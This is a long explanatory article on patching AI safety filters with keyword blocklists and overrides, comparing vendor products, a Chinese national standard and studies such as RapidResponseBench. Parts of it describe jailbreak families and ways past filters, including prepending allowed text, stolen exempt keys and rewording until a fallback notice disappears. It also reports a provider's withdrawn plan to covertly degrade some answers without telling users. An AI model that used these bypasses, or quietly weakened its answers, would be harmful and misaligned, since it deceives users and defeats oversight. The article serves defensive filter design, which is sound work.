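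Finally, the author should record who owns the rule, which reports led to it, what it matched in a trial, and when somebody will review it. Without this record, a colleague who finds "shoat" on the list two years later won't know why it is there, and will probably leave it alone for fear of letting through whatever it was added to block.

### Limits in Azure and Amazon Bedrock

Microsoft offers blocklists in Azure AI Content Safety and in Azure OpenAI, its hosting service for OpenAI's models, but the limits differ between the two. Amazon's counterpart is the word filter in Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* documents the filter, and AWS's *GuardrailWordConfig* lists the settings for each word.

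| | Azure AI Content Safety | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of terms | 10,000 across all lists | 10,000 in one list | 10,000 |
| Length of a term | 128 characters | 1,000 characters | 100 characters; three words in the web console |
| Matching | Plain terms | Exact or regular expression | Exact |
| Where it applies | Any text the customer submits | Input and output, each with its own switch | Input and output, each with its own switch |

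Bedrock's console has a three-word limit, so an author can enter "shoot someone" but not "how to shoot someone", and may have to choose a broader rule than the reports justify. Azure OpenAI accepts a long pattern with several conditions, according to Microsoft's blocklist instructions.

In Azure AI Content Safety, an edit to a blocklist usually takes effect within five minutes. The service reports which term matched, but the customer's own program must do the blocking. The `haltOnBlocklistHit` setting determines whether the classifiers still run after a match. Halting saves time, but the operator never learns whether the classifiers would have blocked the message anyway, so they cannot tell how much the keyword adds.

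The same service accepts up to 10,000 characters at a time by default, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, so customers have to split longer texts. A phrase split between two pieces matches in neither. Since no term is longer than 128 characters, overlapping the pieces by that much ensures that at least one contains the whole phrase.

Bedrock itself blocks the text and shows a message that the customer writes. Each word has separate actions for input and output, each set to BLOCK or NONE. With NONE, Bedrock reports the match but lets the text through, so a customer can test a word on live traffic.

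Language is Bedrock's biggest restriction. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists about 80 languages and scripts for the Standard tier's classifiers but only English, French and Spanish for the word filter, and warns that guardrails don't work in unsupported languages. If the Standard classifier misses something in German, a customer can't count on the word filter to catch it. Microsoft's ready-made profanity list for Azure OpenAI is in English, but customers can add their own lists.

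The products also differ in how well they record the reason for a rule. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service*, a reference page for programmers, lists a description field of up to 1,024 characters for each blocklist entry, which is enough for an owner, a date and a report number. Bedrock has a description field for the whole guardrail but not for individual words, so its customers need to record the reason for each word separately.

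### Blocking "shoot" on the invented service

The invented service's classifier catches 180 of the 200 daily violations. "Shoot" appears as a whole word in 400 messages a day, and 20 of them are violations. The classifier already catches 12 of those 20 and mistakenly blocks 5 of the 380 harmless messages. A keyword block on "shoot" therefore adds 8 correct blocks and 375 wrong ones a day.

The filter now stops 188 of the 200 violations, which raises recall from 90% to 94%. But only 8 of the 383 added blocks, about 2%, are correct. False positives rise from about 1,000 a day to about 1,375, and the filter's overall precision falls from 15% to 12%.

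The fair measure of a keyword block is the share of violations among messages that match the term and that the classifier allows. Of the 400 matching messages, 5% are violations, but the classifier had already stopped most of those violations, so counting all matches makes the rule look more useful than it is.

Suppose the author blocks "shoot someone" instead. The phrase occurs in 24 messages a day, 9 of them violations. The other 15 are harmless, such as photography questions about how to shoot someone against a bright window. The classifier already catches 4 of the violations and wrongly blocks 1 of the harmless messages, so blocking the phrase adds 5 correct blocks and 14 wrong ones.

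| | No keyword block | "shoot someone" | "shoot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added correct blocks per day | – | 5 | 8 |
| Added wrong blocks per day | – | 14 | 375 |
| Share of added blocks that are correct | – | 26% | 2% |
| Recall of the whole filter | 90% | 92.5% | 94% |
| Precision of the whole filter | 15.3% | 15.4% | 12.0% |

The phrase catches more than half of what the single word catches, with under 4% as many wrong blocks. Adding it slightly improves overall precision, because the phrase's precision is 26% and the classifier's is 15%.

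An author should compare a broad term with the best narrow one, not only with having no rule. If one violation is 50 times as bad as one wrongly blocked message, blocking "shoot" is better than having no rule, since it stops about 47 harmless messages for each additional violation it catches. But blocking the phrase is better still, because going from the phrase to the single word catches 3 more violations and blocks 361 more harmless messages, or about 120 for each violation.

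The numbers would be different for a service whose users never discuss photography or sport. For example, a block on "shoot" might be reasonable in a program that helps people fill in tax forms, where almost nobody has a harmless reason to type the word.

### A keyword block can only add blocks

A keyword block leaves all the classifier's own blocks in place, so on its own it cannot let through anything the filter stopped before.

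This one-way property makes a keyword block easy to check, because the operator only has to read the messages that match the keyword and that the classifier allowed. For "shoot" there are 383 of these a day, few enough for one person to read. The order of the entries also doesn't matter, because two keyword blocks can never conflict.

The drawback is that wrong blocks add up. Suppose a list has 10,000 entries and each one blocks a different harmless message every day. No entry would look bad in a review, but together they would block 10,000 harmless messages a day, ten times as many as the classifier does.

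With some product settings, adding a keyword list can let through messages that would otherwise be blocked. In PromptGate, a project's list replaces the company-wide list instead of extending it. If the company-wide list contains "secret" and an engineer gives one project a list with only "competitor-X", that project stops blocking messages that contain "secret". On Azure, a team might log keyword matches during a trial without blocking them. If `haltOnBlocklistHit` is on, the matching messages skip the classifiers, and a violation that the classifiers would have caught gets through. The same can happen in a filter that masks a word before the classifier reads the message, because that word might have raised the classifier's score.

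### Keyword libraries in China's national standard

China has official target sizes for keyword lists, set out in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and supports the procedure providers use to register them with the authorities. Its forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, contains the same sizes.

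| | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 200 for each of 8 risks to "socialist core values"; 100 for each of 9 kinds of discrimination | At least weekly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | At least monthly |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 20 for each listed subject, such as China's history, ethnicity, gender and health | At least monthly |

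These numbers are mostly recommendations. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and the sizes appear in an appendix labelled "for Reference". The 2024 document mostly used the word "should" for them, which TC260 defined as a recommendation that did not affect an assessment's overall result. The main text of the 2025 standard is firmer and states that providers "shall" use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users type. For models that run on a phone or another device, the standard calls for a safety module that reviews the model's output with tools such as a keyword library and updates the library when the device is online. A keyword list suits that job because searching it takes little computing power. According to PromptGate's manual, searching for 100 words takes about 10 microseconds, so searching for 10,000 should take about a millisecond.

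The minimums for each risk add up to only 2,500 keywords, so a provider can freely choose the other 7,500 of the required 10,000. A library of 10,000 keywords would use up the entire allowance of Azure AI Content Safety, and Bedrock's word filter does not support Chinese. A provider that follows the standard will probably need its own matching software.

A big list is dangerous if each match counts against the user. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspending service after three violations in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard keeps the principle but lets providers set the number, which they must announce to users. Both versions count illegal or "unhealthy" content, but a keyword match is only a sign of it. If a provider treated every match as a violation, a photographer who mentioned five shoots in a day could lose access.

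The assessment discourages overblocking by including questions that the model must not refuse. Under the standard, the model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of two banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second, which allows 15 wrong refusals in 300. Many of the permitted questions share vocabulary with the forbidden ones. A provider that blocked the name of an ethnic group to stop ethnic hatred would also block questions about that group's festivals, and could fail the test because of those refusals alone.

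A refusal-rate test counts the harmless questions blocked by the keyword filter only if the filter is switched on during the test. The 2025 standard sets limits on the model's refusal rate, which a provider could read as applying to the model alone. The result would then leave out every harmless question that the keyword library stops before it reaches the model.

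## Writing a disposition override

The author of a disposition override chooses both a condition and the fixed outcome for requests that meet it. Two examples are "if the request comes from the poison-control charity, allow it" and "if the classifier outputs the category biology, send the request to the weaker model". An override can therefore allow a harmless question that the classifier has stopped, which a keyword block can't do.

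A rule whose condition is too narrow leaves the classifier's original error in place for every message it misses, while one that is too broad creates new errors, whose type depends on the outcome the rule assigns.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | What it can repair | What happens if the condition is too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Force allow | False positives | Violations that the classifier had caught get through |
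| Force block | False negatives | Harmless messages don't get an answer |
| Fallback | Both, in part | Harmless users get weaker answers, and some violations get an answer instead of a block |
| Human review | Both, slowly | Harmless messages wait in a queue |
| Log only | False positives, while the operator investigates | Violations get through, but the operator has a record of them |

Forcing an allow is the riskiest of the five, because anyone who can meet the condition gets past the filter. One safeguard is to limit the severity of what the rule may release. Cisco documents such a limit for software installations. A package signed by a trusted program can install despite findings rated up to "high", but a critical finding always blocks it.

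Some products use "allow" in a different sense. In Kong's *AI Prompt Guard Policy*, the filter blocks every request that doesn't match the allow list. An engineer who added a first entry to permit one wrongly blocked question would therefore block all other questions.

A fallback is milder than a block, but the operator has to check what it does in each product. When a Fable 5 classifier fires in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's API instead blocks the request by default and gives a reason, and developers have to opt in to the fallback. The same rule can therefore give one user a weaker answer and another user no answer. Fallbacks also have false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback in the model's first week.

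Human review works for decisions that can wait. In a live chat, a message held for an hour is effectively blocked. On the invented chat service, 400 messages a day contain the word "shoot", so a rule that sent them all to a reviewer would create almost seven hours of work a day at one minute per message.

Logging without acting is useful for trying out a rule and, in an emergency, for stopping wrongful blocks. Check Point's *Configuring policies in SaaS AI Guardrails* advises customers with too many false positives to switch from "Enforce" to "Detect", find the cause, adjust the policy and switch back. The switch covers a whole project, so on the invented service it would let through about 1,000 harmless messages a day, along with the 180 violations that the classifier normally stops. If nobody switches back, later fixes can also fail to take effect. Wazuh, a maker of security software, warns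 that a policy with a log-only setting cannot block anything, whatever its other rules require.

### Five kinds of condition

Conditions on the text work like keyword blocks and make the same mistakes: they match harmless uses of a phrase and miss rewordings.

A condition on the topic can catch rewordings. The software company Redpanda lets customers define up to 30 forbidden topics, each with a description of up to 1,000 characters, and matches messages by meaning. But a model must judge whether a message fits the topic, so the condition has false positives and false negatives of its own. The model may also lack context. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes a checking model that receives only the text of the latest message, without earlier turns or attachments. A user who names a poison in one message and asks "how much would it take?" in the next may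 not trigger a rule about poisoning.

An override that depends only on who the customer is doesn't require judging the text. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* describes policies that switch filters on or off for particular teams, models or API keys (the passwords that programs use to reach a model). Anyone who uses an exempt customer's key gets the exemption, including someone who stole it.

An account type condition covers customers who have passed some check. For example, Anthropic relaxes its biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1, the restricted version of Fable 5.1, for people and organisations in its Life Sciences Verification Program. This condition fails when a vetted user turns out to be malicious or loses control of the account. It also keeps the stricter filter on qualified researchers who never applied.

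The easiest condition for an override to check is the category the classifier assigned, because the system already has it. But if the classifier makes a mistake, the override can fail too. The rule misses a message filed under the wrong category, and a message in which the classifier found nothing wrong may have no category at all. Category conditions are therefore better at correcting false positives than false negatives.

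Combining two conditions often works better than using one. Suppose a poison-control charity sends the invented service 5,000 messages a day and the classifier blocks 60 of them. Of these, 58 are harmless, such as questions about swallowed cleaning products, and 2 are threats against a named person. An override that allows everything from the charity lets all 60 through. If the rule also requires the classifier's category to be "poisons", it might let through 55 of the harmless messages and neither threat. The narrower rule still blocks three harmless messages, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of keeping the rest of the filter working on that account.

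### Lakera's allow and deny lists

Lakera's filter, now called Check Point AI Guardrails, has an allow list and a deny list. An allow list entry has to match nearly the whole content, while a deny list entry needs only a close match somewhere within the content. Lakera therefore tells customers to paste the complete prompt into the allow list, but only the offending part into the deny list.

It is sensible to require a near-exact match for allow entries but not for deny entries. If an allow entry matched any text that contained it, an attacker could put the allowed sentence in front of a harmful request and get both through. Near-exact matching prevents this because the extra text makes the match fail. A deny entry that matches too loosely can only add false positives.

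In an example from Check Point's *Configuring policies in Self-hosted AI Guardrails*, a company blocks mentions of soft drinks with the deny entries "coke", "pepsi", "fanta" and "redbull", then adds the sentence "That mineral water was fanta-stic!" to the allow list. That sentence now passes, but the guardrail still blocks "The concert was fantastic" because it contains "fanta" and isn't close enough to the allowed sentence.

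For a permanent ban, Lakera recommends a custom detector, which uses regular expressions. The manual's sample pattern matches a term only as a separate word, so a pattern for "fanta" would not match "fantastic". It would still match "fanta-stic", because regular expressions treat a hyphen as a word boundary, so the joke would still need its allow entry.

Near-exact allowing is most useful for automated work that sends the same prompt every day. It does little when many people trigger the same false positive in different words, since each wording needs its own entry. Prompts built from a template need more care. If a template has 2,000 characters and the user fills a gap of 40, any two versions are about 98% identical. A filter that accepts a 2% difference as "near-exact" would pass whatever the user typed into the gap. Perhaps for this reason, Lakera asks customers with template problems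 to consult it before they use an allow list.

Lakera's advice to treat both lists as temporary matters more for the allow list. An allow entry overrides every detector in the policy, so it would also exempt matching text from a detector that the customer switches on later for an unrelated risk. Nobody is likely to complain about a message that passes, so an old entry can go unnoticed for a long time. Check Point keeps a history of policy edits for customers of its hosted service, but customers who run the software themselves have to keep their own.

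### Temporal's hard rules

Temporal's sample program for moderating user posts has overrides that can only make a decision stricter. It works in four steps:

1. The program requires the language model Claude to fill in a fixed form with a classification (safe, review or block) and its reasoning.
2. If the classification is "block", the program accepts it and stops.
3. Otherwise it searches the post for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses.
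4. If it finds one, it changes the result to "block", marks it as overridden, and copies the model's classification and reasoning into the record.

Besides the danger of planted instructions, Temporal warns that a language model can make things up, so an operator shouldn't rely on one alone for decisions with real consequences, such as access control and payment approval. Fixed rules should handle the clear cases, and the model should handle the unclear ones.

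This is a good argument when the policy is about a pattern. Deciding whether a post contains an email address takes little judgement, and a pattern search gives the same answer every time, so an operator who has tested it knows what it will do. The two parts also tend to fail on different posts. For example, "john dot doe at example dot com" evades the pattern but is easy for the model to read. Suppose the model misses 5% of posts with an email address and the pattern misses 2%. If the misses are independent, only 1 in 1,000 such posts gets past both. An attacker can combine a spelled-out address with a planted instruction, so more would get through on a service that people are trying to abuse.

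The weakness of a hard rule is that it also overrides the model's correct decisions. If a user posts a shop's public support address to help someone, the program always blocks the post, even when the model gives good reasons for labeling it safe. The rules also override "review", so some posts that the model marked for human review never reach a person.

The audit record makes these mistakes easy to find. The program checks the rules only when the model hasn't already chosen to block, so every marked post had its outcome changed by a rule. An operator can start with the marked posts that the model considered safe.

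In this recipe, the rules run only after the model has answered. If the call to the model fails permanently, for example because the provider has retired that model, the program never reaches the rules and produces no verdict. An operator who wants the rules to work during an outage has to run them separately.

### Patches in plain language

Hard rules work poorly when their conditions depend on meaning. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022), Murty, Manning and colleagues at Stanford and Microsoft tried to keep the form of a rule while using a model to decide whether its condition applies. A developer corrects a model by writing a patch, which is a sentence such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". This patch should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" but not to a report that police found a bomb in the restaurant.

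The patched model combines two answers:

> Fix(*f*, *x*) = *g*(*x*, *c*) · *I*(*x*, *q*) + [1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)] · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the text and *f*(*x*) is the original model's output, a probability for each possible label. The patch consists of a condition *c* and a consequence *q*. The gate *g*(*x*, *c*) is the estimated probability that the condition holds for this text. The interpreter *I*(*x*, *q*) gives new label probabilities that take the consequence into account. The formula is a weighted average of the original and new probabilities, so the higher the gate's value, the less the original output counts.

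Suppose the original model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive, and a patch labels reviews that complain about the food as negative. If the gate gives an 80% chance that this review complains about the food, the patched probability of "positive" is 0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.18, so the label changes to negative.

The zero in that sum is the output of the interpreter, *I*. An override's consequence gives the label directly ("label is negative"), so *I* returns the same constant for every review, and the developer needs only a good gate. If the gate can give only 0 or 1, the formula becomes an ordinary disposition override, which returns the fixed outcome when the condition holds and the original decision when it doesn't. The patch about "bomb" is different because its consequence, "food is good", is only a hint about the label. A review can praise the food and still be negative overall,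 so the interpreter has to use the rest of the review.

Murty and colleagues trained the gate and the interpreter on artificial examples before writing the real patches. They then tested override patches on 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp that they had labelled by hand for food and service. The most revealing reviews were those that liked one and disliked the other, since a patch such as "if service is bad, then label is negative" could then conflict with the model's own judgement:

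| Method | Gave the label the patch called for | Left the prediction unchanged where the patch did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 52.1% | – |
| Extra training, no patch | 53.5% | – |
| Regular expressions | 55.1% | 100% |
| Patch text added to the prompt | 55.7% | 97.6% |
| Learned patches | 79.6% | 99.4% |

The learned patches gave a much smaller improvement over the whole set of reviews, from 91.5% to 95.8%. Most diners like both the food and the service, or neither, so the unpatched model usually gave the required label already. Anyone evaluating a patch should look first at the messages where the rule and the classifier disagree.

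A more controlled test used short artificial sentences. With the patch "If food is described as weird, then label is negative", the model should label a sentence about a weird pizza negative but keep its original prediction for one about a weird waiter. The learned patches got every sentence right. Regular expressions changed nothing, because the sentences contain words like "pizza" rather than "food". Putting the patch in the prompt helped with some of the pizza sentences, but also changed about 36% of the predictions that should have stayed the same. On the Yelp reviews in the table, the same method changed only 2.4% of such predictions, so the rate of unwanted changes depends heavily on how closely the other texts resemble the patch.

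Regular expressions also reduced accuracy on reviews containing the word "star", from 93.1% to 92.7%. A pattern for low ratings treated "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent" as a one-star review. Learned patches raised accuracy to 94.5%.

The gate was the weak point. In another task, the model had to decide whether two people in a text were married. Murty and colleagues wrote seven patches for it, which together raised the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, from 65.5 to 72.9. Six of the seven lowered the score when used alone, because the gate often applied a single patch to texts where it didn't belong. When all seven were available, the system used the one with the highest gate value, which was usually a better choice. Deleting one of these patches could therefore cause another to be applied to the wrong texts.

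The researchers also compared patching with fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 examples to match the patches on the star ratings and the marriage task. On reviews with slang such as "bomb", it needed only 16, but the fine-tuned model then got worse at sentences that used the same words literally. This supports using a few written rules when labelled examples are scarce. However, the number of examples leaves out some of the work of patching, because the researchers had to write templates for the training data and read 10 to 20 of the model's errors before they could write a patch.

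The method also took longer as the list of patches grew, because the gate checked every patch against every text. The system could apply only one patch at a time. The study tested it only on ordinary reviews and news-like sentences, whose writers weren't trying to get around the patches.

### Classifiers that read the rule

Operators today can often skip the special training and instead add a sentence to the policy that a classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard reads. Murty and colleagues tried a similar method in 2022, putting the patch text in the prompt, and found in informal trials that even GPT-3, one of the largest models they could use, handled such patches poorly. Models have since become far better at following written instructions, and commercial products now depend on that ability.

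A model can read a policy and still block a lot of what it should allow. *gpt-oss-safeguard* lists false-positive rates of 10% on XSTest and 44% on OR-Bench, two collections of harmless questions that look harmful, though another policy text might give different rates. Mozilla.ai's wrapper software for the model also treats any answer without a readable verdict as unsafe, so a policy edit that makes the model format its answer incorrectly would appear as a rise in blocks.

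An operator can also leave the main policy alone and put the new rule in a separate check. Databricks recommends one prompt for each concern, so that the prompt's owner can adjust or disable it independently. In the 2022 formula, the gate is then a language model's yes-or-no answer, and the outcome is constant. The check can block a message or rewrite part of it, but it can't release a message that another check has blocked, so it can't correct false positives.

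Databricks also advises rule writers to define the trigger narrowly and include counterexamples. Its sample rule against discussing competitors flags a request to compare two products, but not a question from someone who runs both and needs help configuring the company's product. A similar safety rule could say "flag requests for help shooting a person; do not flag questions about photographing one". The rule writer should test both the flag and the exception, because the 2022 experiments suggest that a written rule can easily affect messages it wasn't meant to cover.

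### Hidden and visible outcomes at Anthropic

An operator can also change an override's outcome while keeping its target. Anthropic did this within two days of launching Fable 5.

At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against requests for help developing frontier language models, such as work on large-scale training systems or AI chip design. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic would not notify the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

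Researchers objected strongly. According to Understanding AI, critics worried that hidden degradation would keep academics from measuring the model properly and that users could no longer trust what they were getting. Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback. Opus 4.8 now answers flagged requests with a notice to the user, and the API returns a reason for the refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and very few false positives, which allowed a faster launch.

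A visible fallback shows an attacker that a request has failed, so the attacker can reword it until the notice disappears. To stop the rewordings, the operator has to widen the override's condition, which then also catches some harmless requests. If the outcome is hidden, the attacker can't easily tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, so a narrow condition may work for longer. The choice of outcome therefore affects how many false positives the operator has to accept, even though the classifier's score plays no part in that choice.

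A hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. A programmer who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question, complain or use another model. Without the notice, they may spend days following bad advice, or publish test results for a model without knowing that the override had weakened its answers. This also hurts the operator, because people can't report an error they don't know about. That makes a claim of "very few false positives" hard for anyone outside the company to check.

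Making the outcome visible probably raises *w*, the number of harmless messages affected, and lowers *A*, the harm from affecting each one, in the earlier inequality for judging a rule. It is unclear whether the total harm rose or fell. Anthropic says in the revised system card that the classifiers are narrow and should leave the vast majority of AI development unaffected, but it gives no percentage to compare with the old 0.03%.

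The new outcome did not address objections to the condition itself. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company kept these refusals, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing systems and partly to stop foreign adversaries from using the model to improve their AI chips.

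## Why a patch catches the reported failure and misses its variants

An overfitted patch fixes the reported examples of a failure but not its other cases. Suppose five people report requests that the example chat service's classifier missed, and all five requests contain the phrase "shoot someone". A keyword block on that phrase stops all five. But the classifier misses 8 violations a day that contain the word "shoot", and the block stops only 5 of them. The block also misses any request for help with a shooting that uses another verb.

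The five reported prompts share a phrase, a topic and an intention, and a rule based on any one of these would catch all five. So nobody can tell from the reports alone whether a patch will also catch variants. The policy forbids the intention, but the keyword block checks only for the phrase, so it misses prompts that have the same intention but different wording.

### Overfitting in automated program repair

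The same problem occurs in automated program repair, where a tool takes faulty code and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and searches for a change that makes every test pass. The tests cover only a small part of what the program may have to do, so a patch can pass all of them and still be wrong.

*Invalidator* (Le-Cong, Luong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a mathematics library. One procedure should repeat a calculation until the result settles, but a bug could make it loop forever. The developers added a check that stops the loop once the result has settled. The repair tool Kali instead inserted a command that always ends the procedure after the first round. This removed the endless loop, so the failing test passed, but the procedure no longer did its job.

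Early repair tools produced many such patches. Le-Cong and colleagues cite an analysis by Qi and others, which found that 98% of the patches from the tool GenProg that passed every test were overfitted. Writing more tests helps only a little. In another result they cite, leading test generators exposed only 22% of overfitted patches, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

Invalidator, the tool that Le-Cong and colleagues built, compares how the programs behave in general. The number of rounds varies with the input in the correct version of the mathematics procedure but is always one in Kali's version, and this difference reveals the overfitting without any new test. The researchers tried Invalidator on 885 machine-written patches, of which 508 were overfitted. It found 79% of the overfitted patches, and 97% of the patches it flagged were overfitted.

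The method needs a correct version of the program for comparison, but an operator who patches a safety classifier has only a written policy and people who can apply it. Unlike the mathematics library, a filter also faces jailbreakers who deliberately look for inputs that the tests left out. The 98% is therefore not an estimate of how many safety patches are overfitted. But in both fields, people stop working on a patch once it passes the few known cases.

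### What five out of five proves

Suppose a rule catches a share *p* of all requests that exhibit a certain failure. If a tester picks *n* of these requests at random, the rule catches all of them with probability *p*ⁿ. To find the lowest catch rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

> *p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five prompts, *p* is 0.55. A rule that stops all five may therefore miss 45% of the requests it was meant to stop.

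| Prompts tested, all caught | Lowest compatible catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Even 55% is too high for most patches, because reports are not a random sample. A tester who finds one working prompt may submit several versions of it, and users who copied a prompt from the same online post will all report the same words. If the five reports come from one source, they are closer to a single observation, for which the lowest compatible rate is 5%.

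The author has usually also read the five prompts before writing the rule. A rule that lists them word for word would stop all five and perhaps nothing else. The formula works only with prompts the author did not use, so a tester has to hold some back. It also applies only to the kind of request the tester sampled, just as Anthropic's figure of over 99% for Fable 5 applies only to the reported technique.

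### RapidResponseBench

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured how much protection a repair loses when attackers alter their methods. They doubted that any filter could resist every jailbreak, and proposed that companies watch for new ones and block each whole class after seeing a few examples. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, gives a repair method some successful attacks and then tests the repaired system on attacks not used in the repair.

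The researchers put the same input classifier, Llama Guard 2, in front of three models: GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They attacked these systems with six families of jailbreak, which involved rewording a request until it worked, hiding it inside another task or a code, loading the prompt with instructions or examples, or leading up to the forbidden subject over several turns.

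One example is very little to learn from, so a language model wrote up to 1,000 more attacks for each family. Each was meant to ask for something different using the same strategy as an observed attack. This step, which the researchers call proliferation, sometimes failed. For example, one attempt to write a bomb-making request produced a question about building a household emergency alarm.

Five repair methods then used the observed attacks and the generated ones:

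| Repair method | How it works | Results on altered attacks, compared with the same strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model tries to write a pattern for every attack; the system blocks any prompt that matches one | Much worse |
| Fine-tuning the guard | The classifier trains further on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts | Slightly worse |
| Embedding | A simple classifier learns to tell attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content | Much worse |
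| Examples for the guard | The classifier sees the five most similar known attacks before it judges a prompt | Worse, but by less than for regular expressions |
| Defence prompt | The system adds a reminder about safe behaviour to the user's prompt | Sometimes better |

Peng and colleagues tested each repaired system in three ways. They first tried new attacks that used the same strategies, then attacks that used altered versions of those strategies, which the repair methods had not seen. These versions differed in such things as the spelling, the surrounding task or the code. Finally, they sent the system harmless queries from WildChat, a public collection of messages to ChatGPT, and counted refusals.

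Fine-tuning the guard on one observed example per strategy cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for altered ones. Both results are good, but the remaining success rate, as a share of the original, was sixteen times as high for the altered strategies (6.4% versus 0.4%).

Regular expressions also cut attack success more than fifteenfold on the same strategies after one example, but they lost far more of their effect than the fine-tuned guard when the strategy changed. Since both methods drew on the same attacks, the difference probably comes from what each can represent. A pattern matches characters, and a request encoded in a new way may share no useful string with the old one. Before the extra training, the guard had learned something about harmful requests in general, which it could apply to new forms.

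The regular expressions in this test were also much more thorough than a typical emergency patch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them by working through roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attacks for each guarded model. It had up to five tries at each pattern, with feedback whenever a pattern missed the attack or matched a harmless prompt. An engineer who writes one pattern by hand after one report would likely get worse coverage.

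Adding the full set of generated attacks cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard from 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over same and altered strategies. The rate only halved for regular expressions and embeddings. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less, although a stronger one did help the fine-tuned guard. An operator with one report can therefore improve a repair a good deal by generating variants, and gains most by retraining on them.

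After each of the five repairs, the guard refused more harmless queries than before, by a margin that Peng and colleagues consider acceptable. Fine-tuning added the fewest refusals. This test was easy, however. The test queries and the harmless prompts used in the repairs both came from WildChat, so the guard had a chance to learn what ordinary WildChat messages look like, as the researchers acknowledge. The collection had also been filtered for inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the harmless messages that most resemble an attack.

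The test of altered strategies is also limited because Peng and colleagues chose the alterations themselves, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a prompt until the repaired filter lets it through. They warn that people who learn which repair method a company uses may be able to design attacks around it.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of particular models. A current model might write better patterns than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024, but no author can write a pattern for characters that nobody has thought of yet. Later research still finds large losses on unfamiliar attacks.

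### Guards that learn from new attacks

Classifiers can overfit too. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 harmful plain-English prompts in three ways. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% of the prompts under the three disguises. The test measured only detection, so some of the missed prompts might not have produced a harmful answer. An operator who retrains the classifier instead of adding a rule still needs to check the variants.

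AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues built in response, measures how far each prompt is from the guard's training data. An unusually distant prompt triggers a small round of further training. The guard reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two training updates, compared with four for Llama Guard under the same kind of training. Some attacks took up to 38. After all the updates, it still had a median F1 score of 85% on familiar prompts.

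*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach reacts to strange-looking text, so it may miss a new kind of harm expressed in ordinary language. The paper also explains why simpler repairs fall behind. An attack in a new form matches none of the existing rules. A store of past attacks helps only after somebody has encountered the attack, and it generalises poorly to variants.

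Their own system has updated the commercial guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, since April 2026. It handles a new jailbreak technique in these steps:

1. Sangfor's security team confirms the failure and supplies a description and at least 30 examples.
2. A language model works out the rewriting rules behind the disguise, such as archaic vocabulary and sentence structure for requests in classical Chinese.
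3. The system applies these rules to stored requests from ten categories of harm, and to harmless requests, so that the guard doesn't learn to block the style itself.
4. After checking the new examples, it selects them according to the mistakes the current guard makes, retrains the guard and tests it.

The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. According to Ming and colleagues, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months without engineers having to take over. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the company's own release standard determined when a threat counted as closed, so the figure needs outside confirmation.

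If other operators can retrain this fast, they have less reason to write temporary rules. But Sangfor's guard has only 1.7 billion parameters, and the process needs 30 examples to start. An operator with one report of a dangerous failure can write a rule while it collects the rest.

### Microsoft's blocked terms

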